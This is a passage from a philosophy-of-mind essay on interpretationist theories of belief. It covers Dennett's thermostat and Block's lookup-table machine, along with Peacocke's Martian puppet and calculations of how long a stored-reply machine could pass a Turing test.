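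Offering the woman a bet would not by itself settle which reading is right. Suppose she could win ten pounds by guessing the right drawer. On the confident reading, she would bet on the second. On the fussy reading, she would not mind which she bet on, unless money is also worth four times as much to her when the pills are in the second drawer. The interpreter can make both readings fit her choices equally well, but only by extending this odd preference to every possible prize. Hardly anyone has such values, so Lewis's principle of charity, one of his constraints on interpretation, counts against the fussy reading. It does so even more strongly if she saw the pills go into the second drawer.

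A speaker's words help an interpreter identify her beliefs only if the interpreter knows what the words mean. Davidson discusses a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and have a true belief, or to mean blue and have a false one. Davidson held that nothing settles which interpretation is correct, and that this is harmless. Fahrenheit and Celsius assign different numbers to the same temperature, but that doesn't make temperature unreal. Similarly, he thought, two interpretations can capture the same facts about a speaker, provided the interpreter sticks to one.

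Dennett thinks the comparison makes ties between interpretations look too trivial, because rival interpretations can make different predictions. He imagines that Brown and Jones have each interpreted a woman called Ella. Both usually predict her actions correctly and expect some errors. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Jones can count this as one of his expected errors, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett holds that if neither does better in the long run and neither can learn from his errors, no deeper fact makes one interpretation the true one.

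Many readers will think there must be a fact about whether Ella intended to kill herself. Dennett admits that the last moments before her death would favour Brown's interpretation, but says that using such details earlier would have meant leaving the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. His conclusion therefore assumes that facts at those levels cannot show which attribution is true, which Fodor would reject. In "True Believers", Dennett also says that radically different interpretations with equal support are negligible in practice for anything as complex as a human being.

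Lewis partly agrees with him. If no assignment satisfies all the constraints perfectly, different compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But Lewis denies that two assignments that differ over beliefs or desires could both satisfy the constraints perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He calls this view a "credo", which is fair because no example could count against it.

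He did later add a constraint for language, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Words refer to the more natural of the possible candidates, so "green" means green, and not "green until a certain date and blue afterwards". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983), he also considers what to say if the best schemes of interpretation tie. Karl's attitudes are then indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. People may attribute to him only the attitudes on which the schemes agree or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them assigns. If the confident and fussy readings tied completely, people following the cautious policy could say that the woman wants her pills, but not how sure she is about the drawer.

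### Thermostats and lecterns

Critics object that interpretationism implies that too many things have beliefs. For example, a lectern behaves just as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted above all to stay there. Dennett answers that this interpretation adds no predictive power, because the interpreter already knew that the lectern would do nothing and invented beliefs and desires to fit. Saying that the lectern stays put also describes its behaviour more briefly.

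The thermostat is a harder case, because attributing beliefs to it does predict what it does. Dennett accepts it as the simplest kind of believer, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler. Even these may be too many, since the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different parts. Because so little connects its states to heat in particular, Dennett suggests replacing "the room is too cold" with an empty formula such as "the A is too F".

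Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear for complaints and enough geography to infer that it is probably cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also buy fuel and check the weather stripping. These abilities require much more complicated machinery, and they make it harder to use the device for anything other than heating rooms. If someone moves it, it detects the move and adjusts. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practically possible, and then it has beliefs about heat and about that room, though Dennett finds no "magic moment" at which this happens.

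Dennett replies that his apparently shallow predictive criterion severely constrains what a genuine believer is like inside, because simple machinery could not behave so flexibly. But the constraint is indirect. For him, an inner state counts as a representation only because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system that the intentional stance already fits. If a quite different mechanism produced equally flexible behaviour, his definition would count that system as a believer too.

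*Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (McCarthy, 1979), by the computer scientist John McCarthy, argues against demanding a sharp line between thermostats and believers. McCarthy held that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that insisting on a verdict for every possible case destroys such concepts without good reason. This is a reasonable defence of borderline cases in general, but it does not establish that the thermostat is one of them.

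Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report Child's distinction between "pure" interpretationism, on which being interpretable as having a belief is enough to have it, and "supplemented" interpretationism, on which it is enough only if certain background conditions also hold. They say Dennett adds the condition that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. By that standard the thermostat is not a believer, because "it switches the boiler off at twenty degrees" explains as much as any belief would. This is in tension with "True Believers", where Dennett puts the thermostat at the bottom of the scale of believers instead of excluding it.

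The condition also needs a standard for "better" that does not vary with the observer. Otherwise, the existence of Nozick's Martians would again mean that people have no beliefs. Length of description could provide that standard. The household robot would then be a close case, since "it acts on its map" may be as short and predictive as "it believes the pills are in the second drawer". Millhouse (2021) proposes a test that is stricter than Dennett's and measures how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If a system has the pattern to a high degree, a short program can interpret it that way.

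Some possible conditions on belief exclude much more than thermostats. Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson's view that thought emerges only in the context of communication and interpretation. This excludes thermostats, but apparently also dogs and young babies. An interpretation also needs stable goals, so Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* asks whether the outputs of language models are consistent enough to reveal any. Conditions on inner workings are the most likely to exclude cases such as Christopher Peacocke's human-looking puppet controlled from Mars. But a theory with such conditions no longer holds that the right behaviour is enough for belief.

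### Whether such beliefs can cause behaviour

Suppose the second drawer contains scissors as well as pills, and the woman wants both. Either desire, combined with her belief that the drawer contains what she wants, would make it reasonable to open it, but she may have opened it only for the pills. Davidson held that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her action. *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) defends his view that explaining an action by the agent's reason is a kind of ordinary causal explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he was opposing Wittgenstein-influenced philosophers, who thought that reasons could not be causes.

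An interpretationist may not be able to say that the woman opened the drawer because of her belief. If she has the belief because it appears in the best account of her behaviour, and that behaviour includes opening the drawer, then explaining the opening by the belief looks circular. An interpretationist can answer that the account also covers her past behaviour and what she would do in other circumstances, so it could have predicted the opening. But this wouldn't show that the belief caused the opening, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it.

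Dennett argues that anyone who discovers a predictive pattern of this kind has discovered a causal power, meaning a difference in the world that makes a testable difference later. His example is a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign, which would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more of the people who see it would form the relevant belief. Changing the sign's typeface would matter much less than changing its meaning. Changing the woman's belief likewise changes what she does. If she sees someone move the pills to the top drawer, hears about it or reads it in a note, she opens the top drawer instead. These routes have little in common physically beyond their effect on what she believes. By contrast, a barometer's falling needle predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

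This seems enough to let beliefs make a difference to behaviour, but it helps less when interpretations tie. If the confident and fussy readings predict the same choices however the evidence changes, no such test can establish whether the woman opened the second drawer because she was fairly sure the pills were there or because she preferred to find them there. Dennett can say that there is no fact about which it was, but someone who thinks that one particular inner state moved her arm will find that hard to accept.

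Lewis can say more, because he thinks a scheme of interpretation should identify attitudes with physical states. The beliefs he has in mind are "in the head" and govern behaviour. On his view, the woman's belief is a brain state, which can cause her to reach for the drawer as any other brain state might. Interpretation determines which state counts as that belief. In his postscripts, though, Lewis says the best scheme is the one that works best for a creature's whole kind, including how its members might have been. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator with a fault. If a hardware state stores a particular number in every other calculator of that model, it does so in the faulty one too, even if its effects there are different. Karl could likewise believe that he is a fool even if the best interpretation of him alone would not include that belief.

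Treating beliefs as brain states also carries a risk that Dennett avoids. If thousands of separate processes produced the woman's behaviour, we might still predict it just as well from the intentional stance, but Lewis could identify her belief about the pills only with some scattered condition of her brain, which might have no effects as a unit. Successful prediction therefore does not guarantee that a belief is a distinct inner cause, and an interpretationist who wants beliefs to be such causes must also make a claim about how the brain is organized.

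## The machine that answers from a stored table

Behaviourists and pure interpretationists hold that the right outward behaviour, actual and possible, is enough for having a mind. Block's lookup-table machine, often called Blockhead, is the best-known counterexample to this view. It can hold any conversation, but only by looking up each reply in a store of lines that people wrote.

In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected to Turing's test by sketching a machine whose designer has stored an arbitrary reply to every input it could receive (Shieber 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*). They thought that with a suitable "dictionary" the machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the ordinary idea of it. Block worked out how such a machine would run and what would follow if it could run.

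### How the machine works

Suppose a judge and the machine take turns typing for an hour. There is a limit to how many characters they can type in that time, so only finitely many conversations are possible. Block imagines a huge team that goes through all of them and keeps the ones in which the machine's replies make sense. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge asks for it. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

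In the first version, the machine searches a list of these conversations:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds every conversation that begins with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It goes on in this way until the hour is up.

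In the second version, the team writes one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on, which produces a branching tree. In Block's (1995) *The mind as the software of the brain*, the stored reply to "Explain general relativity" might be "Ask my nephew, he's the professor". Here is a very small tree about the pills, for a judge who can choose between only two remarks at each turn.

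| Position in tree | Judge's remark | Stored reply | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where are the pills? | In the second drawer. | 2 |
| 1 | I've moved the pills to the top drawer. | Thanks for telling me. | 3 |
| 2 | Are you sure? | Yes, I saw them this morning. | End |
| 2 | I've just moved them to the top drawer. | Then I'll look there. | End |
| 3 | Where are the pills? | In the top drawer. | End |
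| 3 | Which drawer should I open for a pill? | The top one. | End |

The machine starts at position 1, where it answers "Where are the pills?" with "In the second drawer". At position 3, which it reaches only after the judge has mentioned moving the pills, it answers the same question with "In the top drawer". Its replies therefore fit what the judge said earlier, although its only record of the conversation is its place in the tree. The list version of this example would hold four complete conversations and repeat their shared openings.

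McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, shows that the two versions are equivalent. If each point in a conversation has one stored reply, the judge's remarks so far determine what the machine prints, so either version amounts to a table that pairs sequences of remarks with replies. McDermott adds that a convincing table would have to include pauses by specifying when each character appears, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

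### The argument in steps

Block's argument against behavioural accounts of intelligence runs as follows:

1. The lookup-table machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge types.
2. The lookup-table machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything does not suffice for intelligence.
4. A robot could produce every other kind of intelligent behaviour from a stored table in the same way.
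5. So behaviour, actual and possible, does not suffice for intelligence.

Someone might deny premise 1 by saying that the capacity belongs to the programmers. Block compares the machine with a two-way radio. When a clever person speaks at the other end, clever replies come out of the radio, but the radio has no capacity to answer questions. That person has to hear each question first, but the programmers finished their work before the judge sat down, and no signal from the judge reaches them. So whatever responds to this particular judge must be in the machine.

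Another doubt about premise 1 is that the table runs out after an hour. Programmers could write a longer one for a longer test, and Block points out that people have limits too, since few could pass a test that lasted ninety years. A critic may answer that people could go on for ever if they didn't tire, forget or die. Block accepts that this may be a real difference between people and the machine. But to describe it, the critic has to separate the mechanisms that handle language from those of memory and motivation, and a behaviourist cannot define intelligence in terms of internal mechanisms. The table would also be far too large to build, but Block needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

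Premise 2 is the most disputed. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and attributes its apparent cleverness to the programmers. If it prints a good pun, one of them thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation. But if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, Block would credit the machine itself with whatever intelligence it then showed, just as children's intelligence is their own even if their parents did a great deal to produce it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, support premise 2 with familiar cases. Someone who can find square roots only by looking them up does not fully understand what a square root is, and someone who asks an expert for every move does not understand chess.

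Premise 4 extends the design beyond typing. It requires that a creature could receive only finitely many different stimuli in a given time. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in an hour. If these Martians were otherwise very like us, nobody would call them unintelligent because of their eyes. An intelligent being could therefore have senses of this kind, and programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of stimuli it could receive. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a man called Jones and a table that covers every combination of pressure, light and so on that could reach the surface of his body in 150 years. A chip containing this table controls a body that looks like his.

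### Why Block denies that this is prejudice

Step 5 establishes only that something besides behaviour matters. Psychologism is the stronger claim that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do, would do and could do, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently.

Many philosophers suspect that this doctrine unfairly excludes unfamiliar minds. Michael Dummett held that if a Martian or a robot behaved in all the essential ways like a speaker of a human language, we could credit it with knowing that language as readily as we credit a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Block agrees about Martians. He counts the Martians he imagines, who behave like humans, as intelligent despite their very different psychological mechanisms.

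Psychologism can exclude one way of producing behaviour without requiring all intelligent beings to share another. A teacher can likewise reject a copied essay as evidence of understanding without assuming that all students who understand a subject reach their conclusions in the same way. Block even doubts that the excluded kinds of processing have anything interesting in common.

An intelligent being with a strange brain therefore would not refute his position. But it gives no general rule for deciding whether another strange mechanism is intelligent, like the Martians', or unintelligent, like the table.

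### Objections to the verdict on the machine

Critics may say that Block has given "intelligent" a new meaning, because people normally judge intelligence by what a system can do. He replies with a story that the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. A man plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move on the second board, copies the second's reply on the first board, and so on, so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Anyone who took him for a genius will change their mind on learning his method, without changing what they mean by "genius".

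The story shows that people already care how someone produces a performance, but it is weaker evidence about capacities. The man would probably play badly against a single opponent with nobody to copy, so further observation of behaviour would expose him but not the lookup-table machine. A behaviourist can therefore accept Block's judgment of the chess player and still reject premise 2.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts premise 2 but rejects Block's explanation of it. He argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, and that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He follows Wittgenstein in holding that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

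On one version of this objection, the machine's replies are really the programmers' speech. A letter that arrives after its writer has died is still the writer's letter. Similarly, the judge would be reading remarks that the programmers prepared in advance, and the machine would not be saying anything. Someone who knew where the words came from could conclude this without knowing anything about the search procedure.

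Block answers this version of the objection by supposing that a cosmic accident produced the machine and its tapes. The replies would then not be a programmer's speech, but Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. A critic could respond that the replies would be nobody's speech, as marks made by the wind are nobody's writing. But the origin of the replies is not part of what the machine does or could do when someone types to it, so a critic who relies on that origin has accepted that two systems with the same behavioural capacities can differ in intelligence. The remaining disagreement is about whether history or processing makes the difference.

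Another objection is that human beings might turn out to process information as the machine does. Block admits that he is not sure what he would say in that case. If "intelligence" refers to whatever processing humans use, he would have to concede that the machine is intelligent. He compares the objection to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would then exist without giving up atheism. In a footnote, though, Block says he would argue that searching a list fails a minimum requirement for intelligence. On that view, the discovery would seem to show that humans are not intelligent either, which is hard to accept. Most of us would probably give up premise 2 instead, so the premise depends partly on our confidence that we don't work this way. This confidence is reasonable, because people can reply to sentences that nobody has prepared them for,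 and Block says that the experimental evidence, though crude, is overwhelmingly against the idea.

### What the machine's processing lacks

Block argues that he need not define the "richness" he finds missing from the machine's processing, just as we need no better definition of life to reject one that implies paper clips are alive. This is a fair defence of the counterexample, but it gives little help with systems that are more complex than a table and less familiar than a person.

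Frank Jackson took up the problem in his 1993 paper *Block's Challenge*. In their later textbook, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson propose that the machine's later states do not depend on its earlier states in the right way. In the small tree about the pills, positions 2 and 3 already exist in full while the machine is at position 1. The judge's first remark determines which of them becomes active but does not affect the replies stored there. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe determines that the cook will use the sauce recipe, but not what is in the sauce. By contrast, what a person thinks on Tuesday depends in complex ways on what she thought on Monday and what has happened to her since.

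They do not object that the machine's responses are all fixed in advance. If determinism is true, so are everyone's, and adding random fluctuations would not make irrational behaviour rational. An ordinary computer program also exists in full before it runs, but it typically stores information as it runs and applies the same instructions in many different situations, whereas the tree machine stores only its position.

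This answer lets a functionalist accept premise 2. Block's machine refutes what Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call input-output functionalism, on which any internal states suffice if they connect stimuli to behaviour correctly. Functionalists who also require particular causal relations among the internal states can deny that the machine thinks. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson believe that these relations are part of the ordinary concept of belief, so they do not consider the requirement ad hoc.

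McDermott argues that we cannot simply dismiss the machine as unintelligent. He assumes that cognitive scientists might one day write a program that models the human mind. An automatic process could then convert this program into a table, as a compiler rewrites software to run faster. He concludes that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program. He thinks people conclude otherwise partly because they compare a person with the simple procedure that searches the table instead of with the whole table.

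However, optimization can preserve a program's answers while removing the process that produced them. If a program multiplies 201 by 203 each time it runs, a compiler might replace the multiplication with the stored number 40,803. The new program prints the same answer but no longer multiplies. McDermott therefore needs a reason to think that converting the mind program into a table preserves its thinking as well as its replies. He could ask at which step of the conversion the thinking stops, and it may be impossible to name one. But small changes can add up to a large one, and by the end of the conversion later thoughts no longer depend on earlier ones.

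### Whether the machine believes anything about the pills

Block's argument is about intelligence, not belief. He says in a footnote that the machine has no mental states, which would rule out beliefs, but he gives no separate argument for this. He suggests that intelligence consists in having beliefs and other states that change one another in certain ways. If so, a system could lack intelligence either because it has no beliefs or because its beliefs do not change one another in those ways.

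In his 1995 chapter, Block distinguishes intelligence, the capacity to do things like solve problems and make decisions, from intentionality, the property of being about something. He notes that many writers think a system can have intentionality without intelligence, and mentions McCarthy's thermostats. Anyone who accepts that thermostats have beliefs needs a further reason to deny that the lookup-table machine has them.

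When the machine prints "In the second drawer", the words are about a drawer, but Block would say that they have only derived content, which they get from the people who use them. If English speakers decided to call shelves "drawers", the same printed words would be about shelves. A belief must have content for the believer, so printing a true sentence about the pills does not show that the machine believes it. Storing the sentence does not show this either, because the full table would contain "The pills are in the top drawer" many times, along with sentences that put them in every other part of the flat.

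The machine's position in the tree is a better candidate. In the small example, the machine reaches position 3 only if the judge mentions moving the pills to the top drawer, and from there it correctly answers both "Where are the pills?" and "Which drawer should I open for a pill?" Position 3 thus has some of the causes and effects we would expect of a belief that the pills are in the top drawer.

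But the two answers share no source except the position itself. If someone edits the first to read "In the kitchen", the second is still "The top one". In the household robot, a single change to the map alters both what the robot says and where its arm goes. The full tree would also contain an enormous number of positions that follow some remark about moving the pills. These positions need not share anything inside the machine except that each leads to suitable replies.

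Inference makes the difference clearer. Suppose the judge remarks that the pills are wherever the scissors are, and ten remarks later that the scissors are in the top drawer. The machine then correctly answers a question about the pills. A person would combine the two remarks to get the answer, but here the programmer did that when writing the machine's answer. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, something is a belief that if P then Q partly because it tends, together with a belief that P, to cause a belief that Q. No position in the tree works this way, so by this standard the machine has no beliefs about the pills.

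A strict behaviourist will not be persuaded, especially if the robot's table covers all its behaviour. If someone moves the pills to the top drawer in front of the robot, everything it does and would do fits the belief that they are there, so a theorist who counts only outward behaviour must say that it believes what Jones would believe. A liberal dispositionalist such as Schwitzgebel can deny that the robot fully believes this if it has no conscious experiences and draws no silent conclusions, but he too is then relying on more than behaviour.

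Pautz and Stoljar say in *Themes in Ned Block's Philosophy of Mind and Consciousness* that the case seems to refute Dennett's and Davidson's theories of belief as well as input-output functionalism. Block says in a footnote to his 1995 chapter that the machine refutes any view on which there can be no mental difference without a behavioural one, even when it is held by people who reject behaviourism, such as Davidson. An interpretationist could consistently reply that the machine does have beliefs, as interpretationism implies, but would then have to accept that a system can believe something without any of the inner changes by which people come to believe it.

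Block reports that Dennett accepted sensible responses as enough for intelligence, provided that the system produces them without an exponential explosion of search, in which each further step in a task multiplies the resources needed. This condition would exclude the table. But Block points out that it concerns internal processing, so accepting it means accepting psychologism. He also finds it ambiguous. If a system only has to postpone the explosion, a cleverly shortened table might postpone it long enough to pass a test, but if the system has to avoid it altogether, human beings might not meet the condition.

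### The Martian puppet and the particle simulator

Christopher Peacocke's 1983 example concerns belief directly. He imagines a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite number of conditionals, each specifying what a typical human would do given a certain history and present stimulation. It can therefore make the body behave exactly as a human would in any circumstances. Peacocke calls the body a Martian marionette and says it has no propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires.

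The body in the example is controlled from a distance and by stored conditionals, and someone might deny that it has beliefs for either reason. Distance alone seems a poor reason. If surgeons moved the woman's own brain to another room and connected it to her body by radio, she would presumably still believe that the pills are in the second drawer. If engineers moved the Martian computer into the body's skull, the body would no longer be a puppet and would be much like Jones's double with the chip. A theorist who denies beliefs to the puppet only because its controls are elsewhere would then have to grant that the body has beliefs. If that seems wrong, the stored conditionals must be what matters.

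Block's particle simulator computes its responses instead of looking them up in a stored list. It starts with the positions, velocities and charges of all the particles in a person's body at one moment. It then computes how they would move as light, sound and other stimuli arrive, and uses the result to make a robot behave just as the person would. Block assumes Newtonian physics for simplicity, and admits that no computer may be able to do this. But the simulator would solve the same equations repeatedly, so it need not involve the exponential explosion that Dennett's condition rules out. Block thinks it would still not be intelligent. If it simulated someone doing philosophy, it would be computing the paths of particles and not doing philosophy.

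The case for saying that the simulator has beliefs is much stronger than the case for the table. Suppose it simulates the woman, and somebody moves the pills in front of the robot. The machine computes how the light would affect the particles in her eyes and then in her brain. These changes persist and affect what the machine computes later, including how the particles in her arm would move when she wanted a pill. The robot then opens the top drawer. The machine's later states depend on its earlier ones in as much detail as the woman's do, so Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's objection to the table does not apply.

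Block admits that his case against the simulator is incomplete. Part of it concerns a related robot, whose computer uses a description of a person's psychology to deduce what that person would say. He imagines replacing the computer with a tiny man who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing the person's mind. When someone asks the robot for its favourite philosopher, the man works out that the person would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. The man understands neither the question nor the answer, and Block suggests that the robot imitates the person's thoughts without having any.

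The man's ignorance cannot settle the matter, since a whole system may understand something that one of its parts does not. Block himself makes this point in 1995 against the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a man following a program for Chinese conversation would not understand Chinese. Block gives a better reason for his verdict on the tiny man's robot in a 1981 footnote, where he says that its states do not cause one another in the way the person's mental states do. This is plausible if the man works out the final noise in his own way, but much less plausible for the particle simulator, where each computed state of the woman's brain leads to the next in the same order as in her head. Anyone who denies that the simulator has her beliefs must therefore explain why a computed sequence of brain states cannot play the same causal role as the real ones.

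## What a limited test of behaviour can show about hidden workings

Suppose a visitor types questions to an unseen respondent for an hour and gets a sensible reply every time. Block's lookup-table machine could have given the same replies, so they do not prove that the respondent thinks or believes anything. But nobody has such proof about other people either. It may still be reasonable to conclude, without looking inside, that the respondent has the right kind of workings. That depends on what else could have produced the replies and how likely it is that the respondent was one of those things.

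### How behaviour favours one mechanism over another

Behaviour supports a hypothesis about hidden workings to the extent that rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. If a visitor asks where the pills are, a household robot with a map and a device with a written list both answer "in the second drawer", so this correct answer is not evidence for one mechanism over the other.

Now suppose the visitor draws lots to choose one of ten places in the flat, moves the pills there in plain view and asks again. The robot should be right nearly every time, but the device will be right only if the lots pick the second drawer, which is one time in ten. A correct answer is about ten times as likely from the robot as from the device, and three in a row are about a thousand times as likely. The visitor multiplies her starting odds by this ratio. If she began by thinking that an unseen respondent was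 a hundred times more likely to be the device, then after three correct answers she should think it ten times more likely to be the robot.

Drawing lots helps because the person who wrote the list could not have prepared for the result. New situations help for the same reason, and a long test helps because it lets the visitor combine earlier remarks in ways nobody foresaw. Descartes made a similar argument in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (2003), he called reason a "universal instrument" and thought a machine would need too many special parts to match it.

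*The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber 2007) recounts a 1970s debate among philosophers over whether passing a Turing test is evidence of thinking. James Moor considered it good inductive evidence. Douglas Stalker replied that a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure. But this is not yet a rival explanation, because it doesn't specify the procedure. If the machine looks up replies in a short list, we would expect it to fail on new questions, but some other procedure might be just what thinking consists in.

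Observing behaviour cannot distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour in every circumstance. A visitor therefore cannot tell from the replies alone whether they come from a person or from a complete table of that person's replies, at least for conversations of the length the table covers. The visitor can only judge which was more likely to be there in the first place, and that depends partly on the size of the table.

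### How long a real table could last

Block starts from George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes perhaps 100 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version of the machine is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types half the sentences, only those fifty multiply the branches, but the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ of them.

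McDermott arrives at larger numbers by letting the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Even after restricting the judge mostly to the 10,000 commonest words, he counts about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. The volume of the observable universe is only about 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a Planck length being roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres. So the replies to the judge's first remark alone would not fit in it at one per cube. Over fifty exchanges, the tree would have about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ positions. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, apparently a slip in the multiplication, but nothing depends on the difference.)

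Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable. He asks how long a conversation it could sustain in the physical universe, and whether a judge who has seen only a few conversations can draw conclusions about all the others.

For the second question, he borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose a prover claims that two huge networks of points and lines differ in structure, and a sceptic cannot check this directly. The sceptic secretly picks one network at random, redraws it with the points shuffled and asks the prover which one it came from. If the networks differ in structure, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they have the same structure, the prover can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row.

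Shieber treats the Turing test in a similar way. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible sequences of remarks. If a judge tries *k* sequences at random, the chance that the machine responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them is less than *e*^(−*k*/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences, including those nobody has tried.

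A machine that does this from memory alone has to store replies to all those possibilities, and their number doubles with every bit of information in the judge's remarks. Shieber generously allows the machine one bit of storage for every cubic Planck length in the universe, and rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. That is roughly 2⁶⁷⁰, so the storage runs out after about 670 bits of conversation. English is so predictable that it carries only about one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, which people speak in less than a minute. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still run out after about 800 words. Even with Block's lower estimate of 10¹⁵ sentences per turn, 10²⁰⁰ entries would run out at the judge's fourteenth remark.

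A store as big as the universe would also be too slow for conversation, because a signal from its far side would take billions of years to arrive. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, accounts for this delay and recalculates the limit for stores of various sizes.

| Store | Longest test it could support |
|---|---|
| The whole universe | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
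| The largest store whose signals could arrive in time | 27.1 seconds |
| A store the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

All rows except the last use a storage density of one bit per cubic Planck length, which is far beyond any real technology. The limits differ so little because each extra second of conversation multiplies the required storage by about 100,000.

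The weak point in this argument is the assumption that remarks are chosen at random. Real judges tend to ask people where they grew up or what they think of the weather, and programmers who guessed the common questions could get by with a much smaller table. Shieber describes the "cooked demo", in which the tester keeps to a line of conversation that she knows the programmers have prepared. The transcript looks impressive but is no evidence of a general ability. A judge who chose the questions herself knows that nobody could have predicted them. Someone who reads the transcript later cannot tell whether the questions were prepared for, so the same conversation can be strong evidence for the judge but weak evidence for everyone else.

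### Why logical possibility is not enough

Block answers all calculations of this kind by saying that his argument needs only a logically possible machine. A behaviourist might then claim only that intelligence and the capacity to reply sensibly go together as a law of human psychology. Block replies that physics prevents anyone from building the table, and that the laws of physics could be different while those of human psychology stayed the same.

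Block also suggests that the table might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible and can store unlimited information in a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that, according to work on quantum gravity, the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not on how finely its matter divides. This limits the universe to about 10¹²⁰ bits. Block's main reply does not depend on this suggestion.

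If Block is right that the machine lacks intelligence, the reply succeeds on the constitutive question, because being intelligent is then not the same as being able to reply sensibly. But it leaves open the evidential question of whether sensible replies are a good reason to believe that something is intelligent. A machine that typed characters at random could also, by astonishing luck, produce an hour of sensible replies, but this logical possibility gives nobody a reason to suspect that their friends' letters are random. The visitor can dismiss the complete table on similar grounds, since nothing that fits in the next room could contain it.

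She can then conclude that the respondent has some way of producing sensible replies without having stored them all. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the lookup table as showing that enough memory can reduce inference to a minimum. A machine with limited memory has to work out the replies it has not stored.

With Block's figures, each further sentence from the judge multiplies the size of the lookup table by 10¹⁵. A program that keeps a record of the conversation and computes its replies might need only a little more memory for each sentence. Several writers have argued that, to explain how such a compact program could pass the test, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, finds this argument interesting but is reluctant to accept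 its apparent implication that a program could be sentient *because* its size grows slowly enough. However, compactness can be evidence that a program has a mind without being what gives it one.

In 2011 Aaronson also treated it as an open question whether any program much smaller than the lookup table could pass the test. Language models now make it hard to believe that none could, because they converse at length on almost any subject and are tiny compared with such a table.

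McDermott clarifies what shrinking the table involves. Suppose the judge gives his name as Pradeep and tells the machine that he will ask for it later. A complete tree needs a separate set of branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A programmer could merge them into one set and add a place to store the name, but the machine would then be keeping information and using it later, which the table never does. McDermott excludes such devices from the argument because a program that uses enough of them no longer works by mere lookup.

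He also points out that the machine needs very little memory to track its position. Labelling one of 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ positions takes about 61,000 bits, or less than eight kilobytes. Nearly all of the machine's size comes from the rules that lead from each position to the next. A compact machine could have just as many possible states, but its rules would have to use regularities in conversation, such as people keeping their names. So a compact machine's success is evidence of some internal organization, though not necessarily of beliefs.

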